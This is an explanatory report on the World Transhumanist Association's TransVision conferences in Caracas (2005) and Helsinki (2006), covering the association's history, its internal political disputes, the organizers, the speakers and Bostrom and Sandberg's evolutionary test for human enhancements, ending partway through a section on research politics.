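# TransVision 2005 in Caracas and TransVision 2006 in Helsinki: the World Transhumanist Association's conferences abroad

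## What was the World Transhumanist Association, and what were its TransVision conferences?

The World Transhumanist Association (WTA) was a membership organization that the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom and the British utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded in 1998. It later renamed itself Humanity+. TransVision was its conference series. The first six conferences took place in Europe and North America, the seventh in Caracas, Venezuela, in July 2005, and the eighth in Helsinki, Finland, in August 2006.

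Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, credited the word to the biologist Julian Huxley, who used it in 1957 to name the belief that humanity could transcend itself. Max More, a British philosopher who had moved to California, gave the first definition in the modern sense. Bostrom found the same ideas much earlier, in the Enlightenment, for instance in Condorcet's speculation that medicine might keep lengthening life without any fixed limit.

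The practical programme is human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics, implants or other technology to raise human abilities above the healthy norm rather than to treat disease. A healthy student who takes a memory drug before an exam is using it for enhancement, even if the same drug is a treatment for patients with failing memory. Bostrom's list of technologies that existed in 2005, or that he expected within a few decades, includes drugs for memory and mood, embryo screening, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine. Enough enhancement would eventually produce a "posthuman", which the WTA, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly's *Humanity 2.0*, defined as a being whose basic capacities exceed those of present-day people so far that it is no longer clearly human.

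Transhumanists also took an early interest in artificial intelligence, and two terms from that field come up at both conferences. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The classic argument for expecting superintelligence comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined a machine that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one, and so on. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", and many transhumanists came to call it the Singularity. Plenty of transhumanists doubted it would happen. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some thought AI would probably never bring very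 sudden change, and he added that transhumanism did not depend on such radical technologies.

### Founding and aims

Bostrom dated the WTA's founding to early 1998. In *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), the sociologist James Hughes, who later ran the association, wrote that Bostrom began organizing in 1997 and that work on the founding documents began in 1998. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as the founding.

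The association's founders, Bostrom and Pearce, wanted to unite transhumanist groups of all political views. Critics had found some of the movement's earlier gatherings cultish, and the founders also wanted an organization that academics could take seriously, with a scholarly journal and two consensus documents.

The shorter document is the Transhumanist Declaration, which has seven points in the version that Hughes reprinted. It predicts that technology will radically change humanity, and foresees the redesign of such things as ageing, suffering and the limits of human and artificial intellects. It claims a moral right for anyone who wishes to use technology to extend their mental and physical capacities. It names two tragedies to avoid: losing the benefits through "ill-motivated technophobia", and losing intelligent life through a disaster or war involving advanced technology. It calls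 for forums where people can debate what to do, and for a social order able to carry out responsible decisions. The last point extends the Declaration's concern to the well-being of all sentience, including artificial intellects and non-human animals, and declines to back any party or politician.

Bostrom produced the longer document, the Transhumanist FAQ, with major contributions from Pearce, More, the feminist and disability rights activist Kathryn Aegis, and Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden. More than fifty people commented on the drafts.

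For its first few years the WTA had documents, mailing lists and an annual conference but very little organization. That changed after a 2001 meeting between Bostrom, the philosopher Mark Walker and Hughes, who taught at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut. Hughes was elected Secretary. The association adopted a constitution, chose a board with Bostrom as chair and incorporated in Connecticut as a non-profit, which Hughes reported complete in March 2002. He later became executive director and held that post during both the Caracas and Helsinki conferences. Bostrom credited Hughes's energy for much of what followed, above all the spread of chapters, the local and national groups formally affiliated with the WTA. By 2005 the association counted about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, and volunteers did all the work.

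### The Extropy Institute

The Extropy Institute, another transhumanist organization, predated the WTA. In 1988 More and Tom Bell, a fellow student at the University of Southern California who wrote as T. O. Morrow, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they meant as the opposite of entropy. The institute followed. Bostrom and Hughes both date it to 1992, but its closing notice, *Support our future*, gives 1990. It ran a series of conferences from 1994, but its email list mattered more than the conferences because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s.

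More set out the institute's beliefs in his Extropian Principles. The early-1990s version had five: boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The fifth was the political one. Hughes traced it to Friedrich Hayek and Ayn Rand, and summed it up as the belief that a free market creates order by itself while the state destroys it. More softened this principle in 2000, replacing "spontaneous order" with "open society" and writing that extropianism was compatible with several kinds of liberal politics. But in a poll of the email list in February and March 2002, 56% of respondents still called themselves libertarian or anarchist. More than 80% were male, and more than half were under 30.

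Hughes found three differences between the WTA's Declaration and the Extropian Principles. The WTA's founders took seriously the risk of new technology leading to catastrophe, which extropians tended to dismiss or leave to the market. The founders also wanted to engage with democratic politics. Finally, their ethics started from the well-being of all beings that can feel, while More's started from the individual's growth.

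Hughes was a party to the quarrel, and his portrait of the extropians is unflattering. The journalist Alyssa Ford (2005), writing in *Humanity*, drew much the same contrast and added that WTA officials worried about equal access to technology across borders and classes. She had interviewed Hughes, so her account is not fully independent of his.

The two bodies got along better than this suggests. The Extropy Institute became an affiliate of the WTA. By January 2006, More and his wife, Natasha Vita-More, were honorary vice-chairs of the association, as Hughes (2006) reminded the extropians' mailing list in *Politics of the WTA*. Vita-More, who was also the institute's president, announced its closure in *Extropy Institute's Future* on 3 May 2006, three months before the Helsinki conference.

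### Libertarians against the liberal left

The argument outlasted the institute because by then it was going on inside the WTA. Nearly everyone in the association agreed that adults should be free to enhance themselves, but they disagreed about what governments should do.

Hughes represented the liberal left. He argued for a "democratic transhumanism" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) and set out its philosophical case in *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank he and Bostrom had founded. Following the economist Amartya Sen, he held that people are truly free only if they have health care, education and some protection from gross inequality, so a right to enhancement means little to people who cannot pay for it. His side therefore wanted public research funding, safety regulation, and enhancement through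 universal health care. He also had a tactical reason for this position, having argued in 2002 that libertarians cared only about individual liberty, had no answer to public fears about fairness and safety, and could never build a mass movement.

Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the magazine *Reason*, gave the libertarian reply in *Trans-Human Expressway*, his review of Hughes's book. Bailey thought that Hughes made a fetish of voting. He argued that liberal democracy began by taking questions about the ultimate meaning of life out of public hands. Citizens do not get to vote on one another's sex lives or reading, and he thought technologies involving birth and death deserved the same protection. He added that the European social democracies Hughes admired were outlawing this research, while private work remained legal in the United States. His specific examples were narrower than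 that claim. Germany, Austria and Norway banned the creation of embryonic stem cell lines, and Britain banned some kinds of embryo testing. These examples still show that a majority can vote enhancement down. Bailey also noted that elected representatives, not corporations, had ordered the sterilization of tens of thousands of Americans in the name of eugenics.

This is a good argument against bans but a much weaker one against subsidies, which force nobody to do anything. On subsidies, Bailey mostly complained that Hughes ignored how wealth is created. The two disagreed less on the practical question than they seemed to. Hughes conceded that if the rich bought enhancements first, the technology would probably become cheaper and better for everybody else. The FAQ by Bostrom and others had said something similar, adding that a society which found the resulting inequality unacceptable should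 redistribute wealth, or offer genetic enhancements through social security, before considering prohibition.

Bostrom's position was closer to Hughes's than to Bailey's. According to *Cosmos-Politanism*, an article in *Perspectives on Politics*, he wanted the state to subsidize beneficial enhancements and outlaw harmful ones, and he thought the libertarian approach was least suitable when people choose their children's traits.

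Hughes polled the WTA's members in 2003, 2005 and 2007. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), he reported that the left outnumbered libertarians and conservatives together by two to one. In the 2005 poll, only 10% chose the plain label "libertarian", and a few per cent more chose variants such as anarcho-capitalist. Hughes was an interested party, but the gap between his figures and the extropian list's 56% is too wide to be explained by wording. He still denied that the WTA was socialist "in any sense of the term". By his account, libertarians and believers in the Singularity campaigned for the board in 2009 and pushed out the left, his own side.

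### The first six conferences

The World Transhumanist Association (2006) published a list of its conferences on the Helsinki website. These are the ones before Caracas:

| Year | Dates | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 5–7 June | Weesp, Netherlands |
| 1999 | 4–6 June | Stockholm, Sweden |
| 2000 | 15–16 July | London, England |
| 2001 | 22–24 June | Berlin, Germany |
| 2003 | 27–29 June | Yale University, United States |
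| 2004 | 6–8 August | University of Toronto, Canada |

Four of these conferences were in Europe and two were in North America, with none in 2002. In March 2002, Hughes already counted affiliated groups in South America and Asia, where the association had not yet held a conference.

The early meetings were tiny. Sandberg, who had attended every one and organized some of them, told Dvorsky, the organizer of the 2004 conference, that he could remember a TransVision that was just a few friends talking in a hotel lobby. The Yale meeting was the first attempt at a conference that an outside academic might recognize as one. *Papers at Transvision 2003 USA* (2003), the programme that Hughes posted in advance, lists speakers who came mostly from North American universities, and many were not transhumanists. The organizers also booked an opponent, George Annas, a health lawyer at Boston University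 who had already called for a treaty against inheritable changes to human beings. He was to debate Gregory Stock of UCLA on whether humans should accept the genetic path to the posthuman. Bostrom spoke on whether posthumans could have dignity, and Walker argued that people have a duty, not just a right, to improve themselves.

The Toronto conference is the best one to compare later conferences with, because its organizer wrote frankly about how it went. George Dvorsky and his colleagues chose the theme "Art and Life in the Posthuman Era" and gave the evenings to performers. Steve Mann, an engineer who wore a computer and camera over his eyes, showed the audience what he was seeing on a giant screen. The Australian artist Stelarc appeared beside a huge computer-generated copy of his own head, which took questions from the audience. The daytime talks were closer to the movement's usual subjects.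 *The Transhumans Are Coming!* (Bailey, 2004) reported that the Cambridge gerontologist Aubrey de Grey gave even odds of effectively reversing ageing within 25 years. Walker asked what would be wrong with selecting embryos for genes that favour honesty and kindness.

Bailey put attendance at about 125, and the Catholic weekly *America* (2004) put it at about 150. Dvorsky's numbers in *Transhumanism Evolves in Silence* (2004) account for both figures. About 125 people registered, including journalists, and about 50 more came just to see Mann and Stelarc. He guessed that the audience in front of him during Stelarc's show numbered 150. About 20 journalists attended, so perhaps one in six registrants was there to write about the conference.

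Dvorsky found this disheartening. He had spent a year on the preparations, and he sat in the back row imagining that each empty seat belonged to someone who had stayed home to watch reality television. He could not blame the poor local turnout on a lack of publicity. The *Toronto Star* had run an article beforehand, local radio had interviewed Mann, and *Wired* had listed the event. *Reason* and the Toronto weekly *NOW* wrote about it afterwards, and a Canadian television crew had filmed for a documentary. Dvorsky hoped the coverage would bring a bigger crowd to the next TransVision, in Caracas.

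## Who organized the 2005 Caracas conference, and what was it meant to achieve?

José Luis Cordeiro, a Venezuelan engineer and futurist, chaired the Caracas conference. Santiago Ochoa represented a Venezuelan organizing committee, and James Hughes, the WTA's executive director, represented an international one. All three signed the invitation to register, which survives in Fight Aging!'s *Reminder, TransVision 2005 Registration*, a March 2005 post on a website about life extension. Ochoa is the hardest of the three to trace. Under his name he listed a master's degree and a website whose address was the WTA's with an "o" added, to spell the Spanish "transhumanismo".

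Cordeiro is much better documented. The Helsinki conference's *Speakers* page (2006) has a biography of him, which he probably supplied himself. He was a guest professor at the Central University of Venezuela and at IESA, a management school, and had created the country's first formal courses in futures studies, the systematic study of how societies might change over the long term. He was the founder and president of the Venezuelan chapter of the World Future Society, an association for people interested in forecasting. He also chaired the Venezuelan branch, or "node", of the Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, and had co-founded the Venezuelan Transhumanist Association.

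In December 2002 Cordeiro told the WTA that he and some members of his World Future Society chapter were trying to start a transhumanist chapter, and he asked to have it added to the list of chapters already. So when the conference came to Caracas less than three years later, Cordeiro, the host, had a young transhumanist group but was much better established among Venezuelan futurists.

Cordeiro's politics were very different from Hughes's. He had also started Venezuela's first courses in Austrian economics, Hayek's free-market school. He promoted classical liberal ideas in the local chapter of the Club of Rome and was a director of the Extropy Institute. In the quarrel inside the WTA he was closer to Bailey than to Hughes, but he and Hughes organized the conference together. Their invitation does not discuss who should pay for enhancement, which seems a pity, since a poorer country was a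 good place to raise the question.

### A movement that met by email

Cordeiro's reasons for wanting a conference in Latin America go back to a long trip he made there in 2002. Hughes (2002) printed his report in *WTA News December 16, 2002*. It covered each country in turn, often describing only one contact. In Uruguay he met a student who had been among the first to translate transhumanist texts into Spanish. His contact in Argentina worked in marketing and had just left for Madrid because of the economic crisis. His contact in Brazil had translated the movement's principles into Portuguese and was very active, but Cordeiro wrote that nobody in that huge country knew what transhumanism was. In Mexico he lectured to students in Guadalajara but met no transhumanists, who all seemed to live in Mexico City or Monterrey.

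The email lists were small too. Hughes had started one in Spanish, which had 30 members, and a Portuguese one had 20. Together they reached at most 50 people in Latin America, a region of about half a billion. Cordeiro found it funny that most transhumanists knew each other only virtually, and wrote that "we need more physical bridges."

Cordeiro, who was to host the next year's conference, made another complaint at the 2004 conference in Toronto. He told a seminar on writing transhumanist books that information flowed out of America but rarely in. Shannon Larratt, who met him there while covering the meeting for the body-modification website BME, reported in *TransVision 2004 Coverage PART ONE* that Cordeiro's books sold well from Mexico southward but had little success with North American readers.

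These two remarks come closest to stating the purpose of the Caracas conference. It would let isolated Latin American transhumanists meet each other, and this time North Americans and Europeans would have to do the travelling. The invitation was vaguer, offering a chance to "talk, meet and share" with transhumanists from around the world.

### The invitation

In the letter, the organizers said they had confirmed participants from 21 countries in the Americas, Asia, Africa and Europe, which would make the meeting the greatest gathering of international transhumanists in history. They also said it would be the first international transhumanist conference in the developing world.

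Fight Aging! posted the letter in March, four months before the event, when the organizers were still asking for proposals for talks. They did not explain what "confirmed" meant, and some people who had confirmed by then may not have attended. The figure of 21 countries is not a measure of attendance, since 20 of them could have had only one attendee each. The Toronto meeting has a head count but no count of countries, so the claim about the greatest gathering cannot be checked.

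The claim to be first is better supported. All six earlier TransVisions had met in Europe or North America. The Extropy Institute ran the other established series, and its *Extro Conferences* puts all five meetings from 1994 to 2001 in California, with an online summit in 2004. The closest rival was a four-day meeting of a Nigerian chapter at the University of Port Harcourt, which Hughes's December 2002 newsletter announced for January 2003. Even if it took place, it was a national chapter's meeting, and the organizers of Caracas claimed only the first *international* conference.

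Most of the letter was a sales pitch for a holiday. Readers learned about Venezuela's beaches, the highest waterfall and the highest cable car in the world, and the national record in Miss Universe titles. They also got prices:

| Item | Price in the letter |
|---|---|
| Return flight from North America | under $500 |
| Return flight from Europe | under $700 |
| Return flight from Miami, booked early | as little as $200 |
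| Hotel Avila, single room, per night | from $55 |
| Hotel Avila, double room, per night | from $30, presumably per person |

Nelson Rockefeller had built the four-star hotel. The organizers warned that anyone who booked without their help might pay over $100 a night. At their rates, a North American staying alone for three nights would have spent less than $665 on the flight and room, and a European less than $865. The organizers did not mention the conference fee.

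These prices show whom the letter was meant to persuade. It lists no fares from Bogotá, Lagos or Manila, although the organizers said people were coming from Asia and Africa, and they wanted the conference to mark a first for the developing world. They may have recruited Latin Americans separately, in Spanish. The only reader who left comments under the post was a man in Lagos, who asked the organizers to invite him.

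### What happened in Caracas

The conference did take place. The TransVision 2006 website lists it among past meetings, with the dates 22–24 July. Giulio Prisco, a WTA board member based in Madrid, gave a talk in that city in October 2005, and his slides (Prisco 2005, *Tecnologia y Transhumanidad*) include one headed "TransVision 2005 - Caracas". That slide has no other text, so it may have held a photograph.

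Only one talk is definitely documented. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, kept an online list of its invited talks. One entry, the Future of Humanity Institute's *Transhumanism and Bioethics* (2015), is for the closing keynote in Caracas. The full title adds "A Map of the Terrain and Recent Theoretical Developments", so the talk presumably surveyed the ethical debate over enhancement.

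The entry does not name the speaker, but it was very probably Bostrom. He had given the closing talk in Toronto the year before, and another entry from the same list also points to him. Future of Humanity Institute's *Recent Developments in the Ethics of Extreme Life-Extension* (2015) records a talk in Oxford that September, and in 2006 Bostrom published a chapter with a similar title, "Recent Developments in the Ethics, Science, and Politics of Life-Extension". Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* doesn't settle the matter. It gives a total of more than 300 keynotes, panels and similar appearances and names some of the larger events, but Caracas is not among them.

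The Extropy Institute also planned a "Satellite Meeting" in Caracas in 2005, which its conference page lists in a single line that misspells the city's name. The page gives speakers and talk titles for the institute's earlier conferences but no exact date, speaker or subject for this one, and nothing shows that the meeting took place. It would have been easy enough to arrange, since Cordeiro was a director of the institute and was already running the main conference.

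No programme, speaker list, attendance figure or first-hand account of the Caracas conference has been found, so it is impossible to say how many of the 21 countries were represented, how many Venezuelans came, or whether anybody spoke about artificial intelligence. The most likely places to find answers are the movement's mailing lists from July 2005 and the Venezuelan press.

A well-attended conference held mostly in Spanish could easily have produced as few English accounts as a poorly attended one, so the lack of them doesn't show that the Caracas conference failed. Much of what is known about the Toronto conference comes from a few people who happened to write about it in English, and few of the journalists who went there would have flown to Caracas.

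### Dues, chapters and a hundred countries

A conference was the WTA's most expensive way to reach people in poorer countries. Its cheaper ways included reduced membership fees. *WTA Officers and Membership* (Hughes 2002) announced in January 2002 that the new annual dues would be $25 for employed people in the developed world and $10 for people in the developing world. Students, pensioners and the unemployed anywhere also paid $10, so the lower rate was more an ordinary concession than a policy for poor countries.

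People who paid dues became full members, with a say in running the association. Chapters also got a vote, and anyone could join the public email lists for free. The announcement asked people to mail their dues to Jersey City, New Jersey, and someone in Caracas or Lagos may have found it harder to send the ten dollars than to come up with it.

Chapters cost the association very little because local volunteers ran them. By the end of 2002, the Nigerian chapter was planning its meeting and a discussion group was forming in Beijing. The newsletter that reported this carried much more news from New York, Toronto and the suburbs of Chicago, including members' bowling outings.

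The WTA described itself as having about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, the same totals that Bostrom gave in 2005, but only "more than two dozen" chapters. It said its members came from everywhere "from Afghanistan to Brazil to Egypt to The Philippines". AboutUs' *TransHumanism.com*, an entry in a directory of websites, preserves this description. The text is undated, but it mentions the association's incorporation in 2002, and the matching totals suggest that it comes from around 2005.

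Even if every chapter had been in a different country, about three-quarters of the countries would have had none. The real share without a chapter was probably higher, because the United States alone had several. The 3,000 members averaged fewer than 30 per country, and they were surely not spread evenly. A country was listed as soon as one person in it filled in a form. The student Cordeiro met in Montevideo would have been enough to add Uruguay, and any one of Brazil's 20 subscribers would have been enough to add Brazil.

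Membership did not have to mean much, either. Only "supporting and sustaining" members elected the board, which implies that others among the 3,000 belonged more loosely. The number of countries is decent evidence of how far transhumanist ideas had spread over the internet, but it is nearly useless as evidence of organized groups. The number of chapters is a better guide, though even a chapter could be a few friends with an email list.

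The WTA had trouble supporting its existing groups. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *IEET News October 30, 2005* (2005) carried a letter from Hughes three months after the Caracas conference. He was delighted to have a new assistant, Marcelo Rinesi, who was working through "three years' backlog" of WTA tasks. One of Rinesi's jobs was to contact local activists and formalize their relationship with the association. The WTA was also short of money. Bostrom's CV records a private grant of $10,000 for the WTA in 2004, compared with the millions he later raised for his Oxford institute.

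### Latin America after the conference

Hughes did not mention Caracas in that letter. He was about to leave on a speaking tour of Atlanta, Zagreb, Prague, Cracow, Budapest and Miami, and he urged readers to come to conferences in Stanford and Helsinki. The newsletter was about coming events, so a report on the July conference would not be expected, but the omission suggests that the association's leaders had no follow-up in Latin America to advertise.

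A Spanish translation of Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, a parable that presents ageing as a monster people have learned to put up with, came out in *Megatendencias* on 20 August 2005, four weeks after the conference. The WTA's FAQ also appeared in Spanish that year. The conference may have contributed to either translation, but the FAQ also came out in German, Hungarian, Dutch, Italian, Polish and Finnish in 2005, so its Spanish version needs no special explanation.

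Cordeiro stayed active and spoke in Helsinki the following summer. The Millennium Project's *Venezuela*, a set of slides from late 2023, shows that its Venezuelan node, the futures network he had led, was still active and collaborating with Humanity+, the renamed WTA. The node also worked with others across Latin America, but many of the places in the slides are in Madrid, including the city hall and the Spanish parliament. The slides are the best evidence that anything around the Caracas conference lasted, but the node was part of Cordeiro's futures work, not a transhumanist chapter. It is unclear what became of the Venezuelan Transhumanist Association.

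The clearest case of an organized transhumanist group in the region is the Instituto de Extrapolítica y Transhumanismo Perú, though nothing links it to the 2005 conference. Piero Gayozzo translated Bostrom's essay "Transhumanist Values" for the institute, according to a note in the translation, *Valores transhumanistas* (2003, the year of the English original). Gayozzo also worked with Fabrizio López de Pomar on another edition, which carries the names of Peru's secular humanist society and its atheist association. Transhumanism in Peru thus had some support from people already organizing around unbelief, much as Cordeiro had built on futures studies in Venezuela.

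## Who organized the 2006 Helsinki conference, and what did its speakers say about human enhancement?

Ari Heljakka, who ran a Finnish AI company called GenMind, chaired the Helsinki conference. According to TransVision 2006's *Introduction* (2006), more than a dozen members of the Finnish Transhumanist Association, the WTA's chapter in Finland, made up the local committee. The six members of the international committee were Bostrom, Cordeiro, de Grey, Hughes, Prisco and Bruce Klein, who chaired a life-extension group called the Immortality Institute. All except Klein also spoke at the conference.

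Anyone could submit a two-page proposal for a talk by 1 March, according to the call for papers that the British academic Andy Miah (2006) reposted in *TransVision 2006*. The organizers said they would judge proposals on clarity, fit with the theme and the presenter's experience of the subject, and would drop anyone who had not registered by 1 June. Speakers could later submit their papers to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, or to *Transhumanity* if they wrote for a popular audience.

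A student design show was also planned. Humanists International's *(TRANS)HUMANIST EVENT* (2006) included a call for entries by Peter Adegoke, who led the humanist society at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria and co-chaired a transhumanist student network. The show was to be about what happens when people can redesign the human body. It is unclear whether it took place or whether Adegoke got to Helsinki.

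### The speakers

The conference website's *Speakers* page has biographies of 21 people, including Heljakka. By place of work, they divide like this:

| Country | Number | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 5 | Heljakka, Airaksinen, Bogdan, Kari, Valpola |
| United Kingdom | 5 | Bostrom, de Grey, Lloyd, Sandberg, Wood |
| United States | 4 | Bainbridge, Goertzel, Hughes, Vita-More |
| Russia | 2 | Gacheva, Medvedev |
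| Poland | 1 | Campa |
| Spain | 1 | Prisco |
| New Zealand | 1 | Marsen |
| Venezuela | 1 | Cordeiro |
| Not stated | 1 | Van Nedervelde |

Fourteen of the 21 speakers worked in Europe, and none worked in Africa or Asia, unless Russia counts as part of Asia. Grouping them by nationality would change the table, since Bostrom and Sandberg were Swedes at Oxford and Campa was an Italian in Cracow. Three of the 21 were women.

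The website's list of speakers does not show how many people came or where the audience lived. It may also be incomplete or out of date. *TransVision06*, an announcement Miah (2006) posted in the spring, includes Richard Sherlock of Utah State University among the prominent speakers, but he is missing from the website's list. The website also still called Vita-More president of the Extropy Institute, although she had announced its closure in May.

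TransVision 2006's *Speaker abstracts* summarizes what fifteen of the speakers planned to say, which may differ from what they said at the conference. Heljakka, Goertzel and Valpola worked in AI, and Vita-More and Medvedev also planned to discuss machine intelligence. Most of the others kept to the official theme, "Emerging Technologies of Human Enhancement". Cordeiro, for example, planned to talk about engineers taking over from natural selection in redesigning human beings.

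### Two keynotes

William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist of religion at the US National Science Foundation, gave the gloomier keynote. He had co-edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2003 report, so he was one of the few speakers who had experience presenting human enhancement to a government. In his abstract, he declared that modern civilization was doomed and cited falling birth rates in most advanced countries as proof. The United States was the exception, but he thought it might survive only as a "fundamentalist empire". He also cited resource depletion, global warming, weapons of mass destruction, radical Islam and an apparent slowdown in science. He concluded that transhumanists had to lead humanity across the abyss to a new civilization.

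Bainbridge argued that civilization needed transhumanists to survive, a much bigger claim than most transhumanists' argument that people should be free to enhance themselves. Low birth rates don't prove it, because they shrink a population over generations, which leaves time for policies or habits to change. He also doesn't explain in the abstract how enhancement would help. Longer healthy lives might slow the decline, but that was the other keynote speaker's subject.

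De Grey asked whether life extension is an enhancement, as transhumanists usually assumed. He agreed that a world without ageing would differ more from ours than a world where people aged normally but could have wings. In engineering terms, though, wings would be a function nobody has ever had, while a body that did not age would only keep for longer what every healthy young adult already has. He suspected that this was why life extension fascinated the public much more than most other enhancements did. He hoped to persuade sceptics first that life extension is good and then that other enhancements are too.

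The second step looks harder than the first. Someone who accepts life extension because it preserves normal functions has a reason that does not apply to wings. De Grey would have needed to show that the sceptic's real objection was to changing the human condition, and that a world without ageing had already changed it.

### Bostrom's test for enhancements

Bostrom, who had a more practical aim, proposed a rule of thumb for finding enhancements that would be fairly easy to achieve, safe, and free of long-term side effects. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) developed the idea at length and thanked the Helsinki audience for its questions. The chapter is much fuller than his abstract, so he may not have presented all of it at the conference.

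Bostrom and Sandberg began with the reasonable worry that improving a healthy body may be even harder than repairing a sick one, which medicine often fails to do. Evolution has built bodies and brains far more complicated than anything engineers can make, so many people feel that nature knows best. Bostrom and Sandberg thought there was some truth in this feeling and wanted to find out where it was wrong.

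They described a proposed enhancement as a pair (α, A), where α is the intervention, such as a drug, and A is the trait it should produce, such as better memory. They also counted wholly new capacities as enhancements. An enhancement did not have to be desirable, so sweat glands that produced more sweat than normal would qualify.

They called the test the evolutionary optimality challenge: if the intervention would be an enhancement, why have people not already evolved to be that way? They thought a good answer would fall into one of three categories.

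Human bodies evolved to suit hunter-gatherers, and the tradeoffs have since changed. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy, and in newborns it uses 60%. When food was scarce, a brain that used even more energy could be dangerous. People with plenty of food might gladly burn more calories for more mental energy.

Natural selection favours traits that help people leave descendants, but people also want other things, a mismatch called value discordance. For example, humans did not evolve a way to turn off their fertility because it would have left them with fewer descendants, but many people are glad to have contraception.

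**Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution could not produce some traits that would have helped our ancestors, such as a titanium skeleton. It can also get stuck when the intermediate steps toward a better trait are harmful. A smaller appendix becomes inflamed more easily, so natural selection may be unable to gradually eliminate the organ, even if people would be better off without it.

Sometimes evolution has not had enough time. A gene that gives an advantage of *s* takes about 9.2/*s* generations to go from 0.01% of a population to 50%. That is 9,200 generations (230,000 years at 25 years each) for an advantage of 0.1%, and 92 generations (2,300 years) for an advantage of 10%. Bostrom and Sandberg called this gene recessive, which must be a slip. A recessive gene helps only people who inherit two copies, and almost nobody does while the gene is rare, so it would take vastly longer to spread,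 but the general point still holds. The ability to digest milk in adulthood has been spreading for only 5,000 to 10,000 years, and most of the world's adults still lack it, so a pill containing the missing enzyme easily passes the test.

Their example of a drug that makes people more compassionate shows how the test works. The body could presumably have evolved to make a similar substance, so evolutionary restrictions do not explain why it hasn't. Compassionate people probably used to leave fewer descendants. A very compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who came back later, been unable to make convincing threats of revenge, or given away more help than anyone would return. The last step is to ask whether we mind those effects. For society as a whole, more mercy and generosity look like benefits. The drug therefore passes because of value discordance, and it would pass even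 if life had not changed since the Stone Age.

Passing removes one particular reason to expect trouble, but it does not show that the drug works. If nobody can think of a plausible evolutionary explanation for the missing trait, Bostrom and Sandberg advised great caution, though a long record of safe use could outweigh the ignorance. If the best explanation implies that the change would do harm, they expected the intervention to fail or backfire. If several explanations conflict, one can gamble on the likelier ones, look for more evidence or try something else.

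Bostrom applied the test to sleep when a journalist interviewed him about the conference. Caffeine and the drug modafinil can keep people awake, but he was wary of cutting sleep permanently, because evolution could have made people need less of it but did not. According to the chapter, well-fed people could safely sleep less if sleep only saved energy, but it also has other functions that scientists poorly understand.

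### An objection from philosophers of biology

In *Breaking evolution's chains*, Powell and Buchanan (2011) rejected the view of evolution as a master engineer. They criticized rules for enhancement that are based on why a trait evolved, arguing that these rules rely on the assumption that natural selection has shaped organisms much more perfectly than it has. They also argued that a trait's evolutionary history is only indirect, and potentially misleading, evidence of what will happen if someone changes the trait. They preferred to look at cause and effect in the development of living individuals.

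Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, replied that they compared evolution with an engineer only to find where evolution falls short. Someone who overrates evolution will raise false alarms about enhancements, but a proposal that still passes their test deserves more confidence. On the second complaint, they agreed that a complete understanding of the body's mechanisms would make the test unnecessary. Nobody has one, so they offered the test as a supplement to clinical trials and laboratory biology.

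This answers the charge of overrating evolution fairly well. It protects less well against a wrong evolutionary explanation, which can make a dangerous intervention look safe. Bostrom and colleagues themselves mention the "Doogie" mice, which scientists engineered to have better memories and which also turned out to be more sensitive to pain. Someone who thought mice had not evolved better memories because these would use too much energy would have approved the change and not expected the extra sensitivity to pain. Bostrom and colleagues admit that a trait may be missing for more than one reason. But plausible stories about the Stone Age are easy to make up, and a plausible story is enough to pass the test.

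### Virtue, inequality and mobile phones

In his talk "Virtue Engineering", Hughes discussed technologies similar to the compassion drug. Critics of enhancement had accused transhumanists of encouraging selfishness. Hughes replied that people would soon be able to suppress unwanted desires, strengthen their compassion and better understand the consequences of their actions. He expected this to make their behaviour more moral and responsible.

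He wanted people to use these technologies to follow "self-chosen moral codes and citizenship obligations". But citizens do not choose most of their obligations, and the abstract doesn't explain who would decide when these clash with their moral codes. If Bostrom and Sandberg were right, extra compassion benefits everyone else but puts the person who has it at some disadvantage, so the people others most want to take a compassion drug may be the least likely to want it. A drug that can remove an unwelcome temptation might also remove unwelcome guilt.

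Sandberg spoke about whether cognitive enhancement would divide society. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Cognitive Divide or a Mind-Meld?* (2015) confirms that he gave the talk. He complained that bioethicists usually assumed some social effect and then judged the technology by it, without studying how technology, economics, culture and policy affect each other. He proposed modeling different scenarios to find out when enhancement would widen social divisions and which kinds would make society more or less stable. He used a broad idea of cognitive enhancement that included drugs, genes, implants, wearable computers, the web and blogs.

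One speaker, probably Sandberg, also tried to estimate what different cognitive enhancements would cost. Bostrom described the presentation to a journalist without naming the speaker. A pill should get cheaper fairly quickly, but a medical procedure can only get so cheap while people have to carry it out. So whether enhancement divides rich from poor may depend a good deal on whether it is a pill or a procedure.

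By this reasoning, the most equal enhancement discussed at the conference was the smartphone. David Wood, an executive at Symbian, whose operating system ran on more than 60 million phones, argued that smartphones would soon be everywhere and would extend people's natural intelligence. Bostrom doubted that healthy people would want implants soon, because a computer screen gives access to Google without a cable in the visual cortex and is easier to upgrade.

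### Research politics and the Russian tradition

Riccardo Campa, a sociologist at the University of Cracow who had founded the Italian Transhumanist Association, wanted the WTA to defend the freedom of scientific research. He cited Article 13 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects that freedom. He objected to a request by a group of about 60 members of the European Parliament that the European Commission not fund research on embryonic stem cells or therapeutic cloning.

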